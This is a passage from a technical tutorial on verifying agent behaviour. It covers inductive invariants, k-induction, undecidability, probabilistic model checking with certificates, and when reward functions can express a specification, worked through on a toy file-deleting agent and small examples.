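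The step fails because it covers all states that satisfy the condition, including states the agent cannot reach. An engineer can repair the proof by adding "not maintenance" to the condition. The new condition, "not deleted and not maintenance", holds at idle, and every transition from the four states where it holds leads to one of those four. It is therefore an inductive invariant, and it implies "not deleted".

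Induction thus connects two of the four readings from the previous section, because it uses a check on every state of the structure to reach a conclusion about the reachable ones. The check does not require knowing which states are reachable, and anyone can repeat it without trusting the person or tool that found the invariant. Probabilistic systems have similar certificates.

The other two methods also produce inductive invariants. The set of reachable states is the smallest one, since every inductive invariant must include all reachable states. The satisfaction set of "AG not deleted" is the largest one that excludes deleted, provided that it contains the initial states. For the agent, both sets consist of the same four states. If we added an unreachable state, *archived*, with a transition only to itself, the satisfaction set would grow to five states and the reachable set would still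 have four. Either set would prove that the agent never deletes the files. In a large system there may be many invariants between the two, and some are much easier to describe than either set.

Tools can search for these invariants automatically. *Global Guidance for Local Generalization in Model Checking* (Govind V K, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes tools in the style of the IC3 algorithm as among the most effective for infinite-state systems. Such a tool reasons about one transition at a time. For the agent, it would find that the maintenance state leads to the deleted state, check that the agent can't enter maintenance, and add "not maintenance" to the invariant. Generalising from single cases is difficult. If every negative number leads to a violation, a tool that excludes −1, then −2, then −3 will never finish unless it moves to a condition such as "x is at least 0".

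### Looking back more than one step

*k-induction* can avoid an extra condition by using a longer history. The base case requires the property to hold at the first k states of every run from an initial state. The induction step requires that whenever the property holds at k consecutive states, it also holds at the next one. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

"Not deleted" passes with k = 2. The first two states of the agent's run are idle and working, so the base case holds. The induction step would fail only if a path could go through two states other than deleted and then reach deleted. The second state would have to be maintenance, but no transition leads into maintenance, so no such path exists.

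*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes algorithms of this kind for digital circuits. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of yes/no variables that make a formula true. Here the formula describes a path that would break the base case or the induction step. One example is a three-bit counter that starts at 100. At each step the last bit moves to the front and the other bits move one place to the right, so the counter repeats 100, 010, 001. The other five combinations are unreachable.

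The property "exactly one bit is 1" holds at exactly the three reachable states, so ordinary induction proves it. The property "the first two bits are never both 1" is weaker, but proving it requires a longer history. The unreachable states 011, 101 and 110 form a loop in that order, and of these only 110 violates the property. The proof fails at k = 1 because 101 leads to 110, and at k = 2 because of the path 011, 101, 110. It succeeds at k = 3 because the state before 011 is 110, which violates the property. A weaker property can be harder to prove because it excludes fewer unreachable states from the induction step.

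Loops can make plain k-induction fail for every k. Suppose maintenance also had a transition to itself. A path could then stay in maintenance for any number of steps before moving to deleted, so "not deleted" would fail the induction step at every k. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only paths that never repeat a state. This restriction misses no violations, because cutting the loops out of any path from an initial state to a bad state leaves a loop-free path to the same bad state. A finite structure has no loop-free path longer than its number of states, so some k is always enough to prove a true property.

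This value of k may be too large to use, because the solver must compare every pair of states on the path to rule out repetitions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the path's length. Sheeran and colleagues were surprised to find that most of their examples needed only small values of k, but they expect that the method will not be able to handle some systems. They worked at Prover Technology and Xilinx, which were already using the method, so their examples come from real circuits, but the comparison is not neutral.

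Checking only the base case is a form of *bounded model checking*, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps. It can find an error, but without the induction step it doesn't rule out later errors.

### When only one method finishes

A program with integer variables of unlimited size has infinitely many states. In *Global vs. local model checking* (2004), Schuele and Schneider point out that such programs are as powerful as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computation, so most verification questions about them are *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. A particular method may still succeed on a particular program. In their paper, the main difference between global and local model checking on infinite systems is therefore whether they terminate, rather than how fast they run.

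Their 2006 paper gives an example of a program with a single integer x. The program may start with any x of at least 1, and each step adds 1 to x. The specification is that x is never 0.

The global method starts with all integers and removes 0. It then removes −1, because −1 leads to 0, then −2, and so on forever. Removing an initial state would disprove the specification, but none of the removed numbers is an initial state. The method can't prove the specification either, because it would need the set to stop changing.

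When the local method works on sets of states, it starts with the goal of showing that every x ≥ 1 satisfies the specification. None of these numbers is 0, and their successors, the numbers from 2 upwards, are already in the starting set, so the goal repeats and the proof is complete. A local method that handled one state at a time would continue forever with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Schuele and Schneider can work with infinite sets because they describe them in Presburger arithmetic, a logic of integers with addition in which an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true.

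In another of their examples, x starts at 0 and the specification is that x is never negative. The global method now finishes quickly, because it removes the negative numbers and finds that all the others lead only to each other. An automatic local search goes through the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, and none contains the next, so it never finishes.

Inductive invariants explain both results. In the first example, the set of initial states is already inductive, so the local method can stop. In the second, the specification itself is inductive, so the global method can stop. If x starts at exactly 1 and must never be 0, neither is inductive, and both methods run forever:

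| Start | Specification | Global method | Local method | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any x ≥ 1 | x is never 0 | runs forever | finishes | x ≥ 1 |
| x = 0 | x is never negative | finishes | runs forever | x ≥ 0 |
| x = 1 | x is never 0 | runs forever | runs forever | x ≥ 1 |

In the last case k-induction doesn't help either, because for every k, the path −k, ..., −2, −1, 0 has k acceptable states before the violation and never repeats a state. Some k is guaranteed to be enough only when the structure is finite.

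A person can complete the proof by supplying "x ≥ 1". The local method has a rule for this that replaces the current set with a larger one. Schuele and Schneider note that with such help, the local rules are enough to prove every specification that holds. But no algorithm can always find the right set.

They also timed the methods on programs with integer variables, including search and sorting algorithms. For most programs, they proved termination, then inserted a typical error and looked for a violation of a safety property. No method was always best. For a simple search through a list, the local method proved termination fastest, while bounded model checking was much faster at finding the inserted error. On the sorting algorithms, bounded model checking exceeded the 1,000-second limit on all but the smallest instances, because the number of steps it had to examine grew with the square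 of the instance size.

### Halting on one input and on every input

For programs in general, whether a question is about one starting point or all of them affects how undecidable it is. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts on input 5, or whether it halts on every input. If a program does halt on 5, running it will eventually confirm this, but testing inputs one by one can never confirm that it halts on all of them, because there are infinitely many.

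The *arithmetical hierarchy* makes this comparison exact. It ranks questions by the "there is" and "for every" phrases that must come before a condition that an algorithm can check:

- The program halts on 5 if *there is* a number n such that it halts within n steps. Questions of this form belong to the level Σ⁰₁.
- The program halts on every input if, *for every* input, *there is* a number n such that it halts within n steps. Questions of this form belong to the level Π⁰₂.

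The second question is harder. Suppose some method could confirm that a program halts on all inputs whenever this is true. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that, on input n, runs P on x for n steps, then loops forever if P has halted and halts otherwise. Q therefore halts on every input exactly when P never halts on x. If P never halts on x, applying the method to Q would confirm this, and if P does halt, running it on x would confirm that. Together, the two procedures would decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

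Even a hypothetical device that answered every question about a single input could not always determine whether a program halts on every input. Testing the inputs in turn would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if such an input exists. If none exists, the tests would never end, and by a standard theorem no other way of using the device would work in every case.

In *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* (2009), Endrullis, Geuvers and Zantema find the same gap in term rewriting systems, which compute by replacing parts of expressions according to fixed rules. Deciding whether a system terminates from one given expression is Σ⁰₁-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in Σ⁰₁, while deciding whether it terminates from every expression is Π⁰₂-complete.

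Extending a question to all starting points doesn't always make it harder. A system is *confluent* if, whenever rewriting an expression can lead to two different results, further rewriting can turn both into the same expression. Endrullis and colleagues show that deciding confluence is Π⁰₂-complete both for one expression and for all expressions. Confluence for one expression already requires a common continuation for every pair of results that rewriting can produce from it.

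Many practical claims cover more than one input but not every input. *Local Termination*, a paper on termination from a chosen set of starting points, gives a function that halts on every integer from 0 upwards but runs forever on negative numbers. No one can prove that it halts on every input, but users who only supply integers from 0 upwards just need it to halt on those, and it does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

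In 1953 Henry Rice generalised Turing's result from halting to almost every question about what a program computes. His theorem concerns properties of the function from inputs to outputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs "delete" would also decide the halting problem. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then outputs "delete". Q never outputs "delete" exactly when P never halts on x.

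Rice's theorem applies to claims about one input as well as claims about all inputs. "The program outputs 'delete' on input 5" is also a property of the function it computes, and the same program Q shows that this property is undecidable. Limiting a specification to one designated input may still place the question lower in the arithmetical hierarchy.

But the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that answers correctly for every program. Someone can still prove that a particular program meets its specification, as the proofs about the integer x show. A tool can also be right whenever it answers "yes" or "no", as long as it is allowed to sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever. Schuele and Schneider's bounded methods, for example, return "unknown" when they have not examined enough steps.

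Properties of how a program runs, as opposed to what it computes, can also be decidable. For example, an algorithm can determine whether a program halts on input 5 within a thousand steps by running it for that many steps. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to finite structures, because a model checker can examine all their states. A neural network with a fixed number of operations and inputs of fixed precision always halts and has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, an algorithm can therefore check any property of its outputs that is decidable for each input, but the number of inputs is an obstacle.

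## What changes when behaviour is probabilistic?

In the six-state agent, each transition is either present or absent. "AG not deleted" holds at idle because no transition leads into maintenance. Suppose a bug sends the agent from working into maintenance one time in a hundred. "AG not deleted" then fails at idle, and it would also fail if the bug occurred one time in a billion. Engineers distinguish these cases by assigning probabilities to the transitions and setting a limit on the risk of deletion.

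### The agent with probabilities

The new version of the agent handles a single task:

- idle leads to working;
- working leads to maintenance with probability 0.01 and to asking with probability 0.99;
- asking leads to done or back to working, with probability 0.5 each;
- maintenance leads to deleted;
- done and deleted lead only to themselves.

A structure with a probability on every transition is a *Markov chain*. Let w be the chance of deletion from working and a the chance from asking. Deletion is certain from maintenance and impossible from done, so

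w = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × a,

a = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × w.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives w = 0.01 + 0.495w, so w = 0.01 / 0.505, or about 1.98%. The chance from asking is half of that, about 0.99%. The chance from idle is also about 1.98%, because idle always leads to working.

Suppose the specification limits the chance of deletion to at most 2%. In PCTL, the probabilistic version of CTL, the formula for this is P≤0.02 [F deleted]. A state satisfies the formula if the total probability of reaching deleted from that state is at most 0.02. The agent therefore satisfies it at idle but not at maintenance.

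Maintenance is now reachable, so the initial-state and reachable-state readings give different results, whereas for AG formulas they always agreed. They differ here because the risk at idle is an average of the risks at later states, and a low average can include a few very high values. The reachable-state reading is useless for a limit of this kind because it turns a 2% limit into a complete ban. If the agent can reach deleted at all, then deleted is a reachable state, and the chance of deletion there is 100%.

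A fifth reading averages the risk over the start distribution. If 1% of runs begin in maintenance and the rest in idle, the overall risk is 0.99 × 1.98% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2.96%, which exceeds the limit. Because the risk from idle is already just under the limit, the average stays within it only if no more than about one run in 5,000 begins in maintenance.

Probabilities also change how we evaluate endless loops. "AF done" failed at idle in the original agent because the person might ask for changes forever. That run still exists, but the probability of returning from asking to working n times in a row is 0.495ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The task therefore ends in done or deleted with probability 1 (*almost surely*), without any fairness assumption.

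If done leads back to idle, tasks repeat forever. The files survive each task with probability 98.02%, so the chance that they are gone is about 50% after 35 tasks and about 86% after 100. In the long run, deletion is certain from every state, so no state satisfies a limit below 100% on the probability of "eventually deleted". An engineer who wants a limit that the agent can meet has to set it per task or per period of time.

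### Which states a probabilistic model checker reports on

*On-the-fly Probabilistic Model Checking* (Latella, Loreti and Massink, 2014) applies the distinction between global and local methods to probabilistic systems. For the agent, a global method would solve equations like those above for all six states.

Their local algorithm for a deadline of k steps first explores forwards for up to k steps. If it finds no target state, it stops, because the probability is 0. Otherwise it works backwards from the target states it has found. For example, when it computes the chance of deletion within two steps of asking, it visits done, working and maintenance but not deleted, so the answer is 0. With a deadline of three steps, it reaches deleted through working and maintenance, a path with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%.

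Latella and colleagues note that global algorithms have been more popular for probabilistic systems and have the clear advantage of giving results for all states. However, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, often computes a property's value at every state but usually reports only the value at the initial state, according to its manual page *Filters*. For the agent, it would report 1.98%, and it would return "true" for the 2% limit.

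To get another reading, a user has to specify a *filter*. The filter "forall" checks every reachable state and would return "false" for the agent, while "max" would return a risk of 100%. PRISM's *Multiple Initial States* describes how a user can also declare several initial states. If idle and maintenance are both initial, PRISM reports the range from 1.98% to 100%, and the 2% limit fails because it must hold at both. The filter "avg" weights every state equally, so it would report about 51% for these two states instead of the 2.96% that the start distribution implies. To get 2.96%, the user can add an initial state that leads to idle with probability 0.99 and to maintenance with probability 0.01.

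Expected rewards work the same way. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, a bound on a reward is true in a state if the expected reward from that state meets the bound. If there is any chance of never reaching the target, PRISM defines the expected reward accumulated before reaching it as infinite. When time is measured as a reward, the agent's expected time to reach done from idle is therefore infinite, even though it finishes 98% of its tasks.

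### Checking a trained policy

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes the probabilities of the actions, the result is a Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses this to check neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The method doesn't analyse the inside of the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. Starting from the initial state, the tool gets the action probabilities from the network, adds every state that those actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then combines the policy's action probabilities with the transition probabilities. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.06. When no new states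 appear, the tool passes the chain to the model checker Storm.

Gross and Spieker tested the method on simplified video games. They compared it with an older shortcut that follows only the most likely action in each state, and with a check of the whole game without any policy, which gives the highest probability any policy could reach.

| Game and event | Most likely actions | Actual policy | No policy |
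|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Crazy Climber: the climber is hit | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |
| Avoidance: the agent hits an obstacle | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision risk of zero, while the actual policy is certain to collide. This is probably because, as with the agent with repeated tasks, even a small chance of a bad move becomes a certainty if it recurs forever. The shortcut evaluates a different policy from the one that would run, and that policy never reaches the states where the collisions happen.

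The savings are also limited. In all three games, the actual policy reaches as many states as can be reached without a policy. A policy that gives some probability to nearly every action excludes very little, so checking only the reachable states may mean checking almost every state. The method also needs a complete model of the game with finitely many states, and it works only for policies without memory.

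*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the same approach to small open language models. The tool describes each state in a prompt and extracts an action from the model's answer. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result therefore covers one combination of language model, prompt, seed and answer parser, and a reworded prompt would require a new check.

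One task was to cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, a Mistral model, had a risk of exactly 0, but it reached only four cells and the shortest path to the goal covers seven, so it never reached the goal. Gross and colleagues ran these models on a single personal computer and did not try to optimise the prompts. The results therefore show that the check is feasible, but they are little evidence of how well larger models would do.

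### When one policy is best from every state

A model checker evaluates a given policy. Someone who is looking for the best policy must also decide from which state it should be best. In a finite problem with discounted rewards, this decision turns out not to matter, because some policy is best from all states at once. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. Then

V*(s) = R(s) + γ × (the highest expected value of V* at the next state, over all actions available in s).

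This is the Bellman equation for the best value. The best action in s depends only on what can happen after s, not on where the run began. An agent that takes such an action in every state gets the highest possible value from every state.

A policy that is best from one state need not be best from the others. The original agent cannot reach maintenance from idle. If it could choose in maintenance between "erase", which leads to deleted, and "exit", which leads to idle, then with the rewards from the first section the value at maintenance would be −9 under "erase" and about 1.23 under "exit". The value at idle would be 1.37 either way, so a policy that erases the files in maintenance would be optimal from idle.

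The same freedom appears in a standard way of computing policies, a linear program described in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025). Its unknowns are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. These numbers determine the policy at the states the agent visits, but at any other state the policy "can be chosen arbitrarily".

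A start distribution that gives every state positive probability removes this freedom. A policy's shortfall from the best possible value is never negative at any state, so if the average shortfall is zero and every state counts towards the average, the shortfall must be zero at every state.

### When the best policy depends on the start

With a constraint on expected cost, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose an idle agent receives a small or a large job with equal probability. A small job earns 1 without risk. On a large job, the agent can work slowly, which earns 1 without risk, or fast, which earns 3 but has a 4% chance of deleting the files. The overall chance of deletion must be at most 2%.

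- If every run begins in idle, only half of the runs involve a large job. The agent can always work fast, since the overall risk is exactly 2%.
- If every run begins with a large job, working fast every time would carry a risk of 4%. The best permitted policy is to work fast half of the time.
- If half of the runs begin in idle and half with a large job, three quarters of all runs involve a large job. The agent can work fast on two thirds of them.

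The large job is the same in all three cases, but the best way to handle it depends on how often the agent gets one. Without the limit, working fast would be best from every initial state. Osogami and Morimura note that the best policy for the standard expected cost does not depend on the initial state, but that it can under some constraints and other objectives.

The example also violates *Bellman's principle of optimality*, under which an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. The best policy from idle always works fast on a large job. But once a large job arrives, the risk is 4%, so someone who applied the 2% limit afresh at that point would reject the policy. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that this can happen even when the optimal policy is unique, if the constraints apply to the expected frequencies of states and actions. Constraints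 on each individual run do not cause the problem.

One remedy is a policy that stores the initial state and uses it to choose actions. It would always work fast if the run started in idle and would work fast half of the time if the run started with a large job, which keeps the risk at 2% in both cases. Tercan and Ozay point out that this requires solving a separate problem for each initial state, which is impractical if there are many.

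They instead estimate how much an existing policy can lose when the start distribution changes. Their most accurate method in numerical tests replaces the constraint with a penalty. Suppose the engineer has solved the problem for runs that begin with a large job. There, working fast adds 2 to the reward and 4 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty is 2 / 0.04 = 50 per deletion. For runs from idle, the engineer drops the limit, subtracts this penalty for each deletion, and adds a credit of 50 × 0.02 = 1 for the permitted risk. The best total in this new problem is 2, and no policy that respects the limit can earn more. The old policy, which works fast half of the time, earns 1.5 from idle, so it loses at most 0.5. In this case it loses exactly that much, because always working fast earns 2. In general the method gives only an upper bound on the loss, but the engineer doesn't have to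 solve the constrained problem again.

### Certificates for probabilistic behaviour

Computing the risk at every state is impossible if there are infinitely many states, as when the state includes a position or a temperature. A *supermartingale certificate*, the probabilistic counterpart of an inductive invariant, replaces the computation with an inequality that someone can check state by state. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

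A function W proves a limit on the risk of deletion if it is never negative, is at least 1 at deleted, and doesn't rise in expectation on any transition. The chance of deletion from a state s is then at most W(s). Let q be the chance of reaching deleted from s within some number of steps. Since W is at least 1 at deleted and never negative elsewhere, its expected value after those steps is at least q. That expected value can't exceed its starting value, W(s), so q can't either.

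For the one-task agent, these numbers work:

| State | W | Expected W after one step |
|---|---|---|
| idle | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| working | 0.02 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 |
| asking | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 |
| done | 0 | 0 |
| maintenance | 1 | 1 |
| deleted | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the value in the last column is no higher than the value in the column before it, so the chance of deletion from idle is at most 2%. The exact risk, 1.98%, does not appear in the proof.

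Specifications about what happens infinitely often need a different certificate. Let A and B be two sets of states, and suppose the requirement is that a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. Combinations of such *Streett conditions* can express every LTL formula, if the state also records the progress of an automaton that tracks the formula. The certificate consists of a set I of states and a function W on I that is never negative. It must meet these conditions:

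- every run begins in I, and never leaves it, with probability 1;
- at states of I that are in A but not in B, W falls in expectation by at least some fixed amount ε > 0;
- at states of I that are in neither A nor B, W does not rise in expectation.

At states in B, W may rise by any amount. If a run kept returning to A without visiting B again, W would have to keep falling on average, which is impossible because W can't drop below zero. The requirement therefore holds almost surely.

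To prove that the agent's task ends, let A contain all six states and B only done and deleted. Let W be 5 at idle, 4 at working, 3 at asking, 1 at maintenance, and 0 at done and deleted. From working, the expected next value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.98, a fall of 1.02. From idle, asking and maintenance, the expected fall is exactly 1. The task therefore ends with probability 1, even though a run could loop forever between working and asking.

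*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced certificates of this kind for all *omega-regular* specifications, a class that includes LTL. These certificates prove that a specification holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to other probabilities.

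Finding a suitable W is harder than checking one. A common method is to choose a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and use a solver to search for coefficients that satisfy the inequalities. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the condition that W is never negative, and reports that this substantially raises the success rate of such searches.

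### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning may be another source of certificates, because many of its algorithms already estimate the value of each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that if a policy satisfies the specification almost surely, its value function under a suitable reward can be turned into a certificate.

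Their first reward is 1 in every state of B, 1 in every state from which the run will never visit A or B again, and 0 elsewhere. With discount factor γ, no value can exceed 1 / (1 − γ). The certificate is the distance from this maximum:

W(s) = 1 / (1 − γ) − V(s).

As the run gets closer to the rewarded states, the rewards come sooner, so V rises and W falls. The agent gets a reward of 1 in done and deleted. With γ = 0.9, the maximum of V is 10. W is about 3.85 at idle, 3.17 at working, 2.43 at asking, 1 at maintenance and 0 at done and deleted. From every state except done and deleted, W falls in expectation by at least 0.68, so it is a valid certificate that the task ends.

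The theorem requires that the set I be known and that the expected time to reach a rewarded state have a common upper limit for all starting points in I that are in A but not in B. The designer must also know from which states the policy will never visit A or B again. Abate and colleagues call this generally unrealistic, although requirements of the form "visit B infinitely often" avoid the problem. Their second design can be built from the specification alone. It rewards states in B, penalises states in A outside B, and discounts only at those states. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, and there must be a limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B.

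Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid where the agent slips sideways a third of the time. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that does not. The certificates passed the check for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight, whose probabilities of success, according to PRISM, ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. They took I to be the set of states reachable from one fixed initial state, so each certificate covers only runs from that state.

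These tests confirm the theorem on problems that PRISM could already solve. The values were exact because, on a finite grid, they are the solution of a system of linear equations. In a large or continuous problem, a neural network would have to approximate them, and its errors could break the inequalities. An approximate value function that passes the check at every state of I is still a valid certificate. If the function fails the check, the policy or the approximation may be at fault, and Abate and colleagues leave open how to find and correct errors in the approximation.

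## When does a reward function express a specification?

An engineer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning conveys the specification through a reward function rather than a formula, and training searches for a policy with a high value. The reward function expresses the specification if the policies with the highest values are the ones that meet it. But a policy has a separate value at every state, so the engineer must also decide at which states to compare policies.

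### Two definitions of a correct reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) says that a reward function *realises* a task if the policies' values at the start state rank them as the task requires. If the task is to follow one target policy, that policy must have a higher start-state value than every other policy. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) calls a reward *correct* if the target policy is the one policy that is optimal from every state.

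The six-state agent shows the difference. Suppose again that it can choose between "erase" and "exit" in maintenance, and that the engineer wants it to submit its results and exit. With a reward of 1 in done and −1 in deleted, this policy is the only one that is optimal from every state, so the reward is correct in the sense of Sowerby and colleagues. But no reward realises the task from idle, because the choice in maintenance does not affect the value at idle. The same is true when the agent can reach a state but the target policy avoids it.

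### A one-step example

In a simple example, there are two states, a and b, and two actions, 0 and 1. A run begins in a or b, the agent acts once, and the run ends. The reward for action x in state s is r(s, x). The four deterministic policies are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the action in a and the second is the action in b.

If every run begins in a, the values are

V(00) = V(01) = r(a, 0),

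V(10) = V(11) = r(a, 1).

Policies 00 and 01 differ only at b, and the rewards for actions in b do not appear in the value at a, so no reward can make 00 better than 01. If we evaluate the policies at both states, a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1 separates them. Policy 00 then has value 1 at both states, while 01 has value 1 at a and 0 at b.

Abel and colleagues also mention an all-state version of their definition, under which every acceptable policy must be better than every unacceptable one at every state. No reward would pass, because policies 00 and 01 still tie at state a. The definition of Sowerby and colleagues is less strict, since it only requires that every other policy fall short of the target at some state.

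Now suppose that a run is equally likely to begin in a or b, and write J for a policy's average value:

J(00) = ½ r(a, 0) + ½ r(b, 0)

J(11) = ½ r(a, 1) + ½ r(b, 1)

J(01) = ½ r(a, 0) + ½ r(b, 1)

J(10) = ½ r(a, 1) + ½ r(b, 0)

Each of the four rewards occurs once in the first two lines and once in the last two, so

J(00) + J(11) = J(01) + J(10).

A reward for the task "take the same action in both states" would have to give 00 and 11 higher values than both 01 and 10. The left side of the equation would then be larger than the right, which is impossible. The equation also holds if a run begins in a with some other probability p, because p and 1 − p replace the two weights of 1/2. Looking at each state separately doesn't help either. If 00 and 11 are both optimal at a and at b, then both actions are equally good in each state, so 01 and 10 are optimal too.

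Adding weight to b broke the tie between 00 and 01, but it can't fix this failure. The reward scores each action separately, while the task requires two actions to match. If a run visited a and then b, a reward that depends on the history could be higher when the agent repeats its action. In the one-step example, even a history-dependent reward would fail, because each run contains only one action. "The same action in both states" is a property of all the policy's runs together, as "EF done" was for the six-state agent.

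### Which tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task in finite environments:

- *a set of acceptable policies*, all of which must be better than every other policy;
- *an ordering of policies*, which can also rank bad policies, for example to say that doing nothing is better than walking into a fire;
- *an ordering of trajectories*, which ranks runs of a fixed length by their total discounted reward.

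They only consider *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history. Their main theorem is that, for each kind of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. The proof uses a two-state task with the same structure as the one above. A more natural example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction the agent chooses. No Markov reward makes the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" better than all the others.

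Whether a reward function can express a set of acceptable policies also depends on whether those policies must have equal value. Suppose the task in the one-step example is to use action 0 in at least one state, so that only 11 is unacceptable. If 00, 01 and 10 must have the same value, the equation above gives 11 that value too, so no reward function can separate it from the others. If their values may differ, a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1 expresses the task. When both starting states are equally likely, 00 has value 1, 01 and 10 have value ½, and 11 has value 0.

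Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Once the algorithm has computed these numbers, the value is a linear expression in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm then works as follows:

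1. List the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and this value to exceed that of every fringe policy by at least ε.
3. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return these rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

The other unacceptable policies need no constraints of their own. Any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, such a sequence of changes from an acceptable policy would have to include a fringe policy, which would lower the value. So the optimal policy is acceptable, and the sequence from any unacceptable policy to it includes a fringe policy. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than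 that fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one.

Suppose the target in the one-step example is 00 and runs are equally likely to start in either state. The fringe is then 01 and 10. The constraints require action 0 to earn more than action 1 in each state, which also puts 11 last. If every run starts in a instead, the constraint for 01 becomes r(a, 0) ≥ r(a, 0) + ε. No positive ε satisfies this, so the algorithm outputs that no reward exists.

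The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be huge. An ordering of all the deterministic policies for 30 states and two actions has more than a billion entries. The result also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits a given policy ordering is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

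Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by generating random tasks in small random environments, typically with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. They tested 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly all settings, there were some tasks that no reward function could express, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are not limited to contrived examples. But people don't choose their tasks at random, so we can't infer from this experiment how often a reward function fails to express a realistic specification.

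A second experiment used a reward designed for two very cautious policies on a small grid with a goal and a fire. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, soon learned one of the two policies from this reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison counted only the states that the learned policy reaches, so a learner could get a perfect score despite choosing wrong actions in other states.

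### Finding a reward that is correct at every state

If the reward may depend on the action, a correct reward for a single target policy always exists. The engineer can assign a reward of 1 to the target policy's action in each state and 0 to any other action. The target policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, from every state.

Sowerby and colleagues study the harder case in which the reward depends only on the state. No such reward works in the one-step example, because the agent's action does not change the state for which it is rewarded. On a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and lava, they generated about ten million random state rewards, and only about 5,000 were correct for their target policy. Their method is again a linear program, but its constraints require the target policy's action at every state to be better than every other action there by at least a margin δ.

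Correct rewards can differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. The usual reward on this grid is −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The linear program produced about −0.02, 0.61 and −1. Over 100,000 steps of Q-learning, the learner's preferred action matched the target in 88,364 steps with the linear program's reward and in 83,666 with the usual one. The definition of correctness concerns only the optimal policy, so an agent that stops learning early may still act wrongly in some states even if the reward is correct.

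### A reward that fits one environment but not another

A reward function that expresses a task in one environment may not express it in another with the same states and actions. Suppose an agent starts in the left or right room with equal probability, and should take action 1 in the left room and action 2 in the right. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other room. An agent that follows the target policy therefore ends up in the left room and stays there, so a reward of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right expresses the task. In the second environment, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent ends up in the right room instead, so the two rewards must be swapped.

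Abel and colleagues use this example to prove that a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of two environments without any single reward function expressing it in both. Their proof covers only reward functions that depend on the state alone. A reward given directly for the two wanted actions would express the task in both environments.

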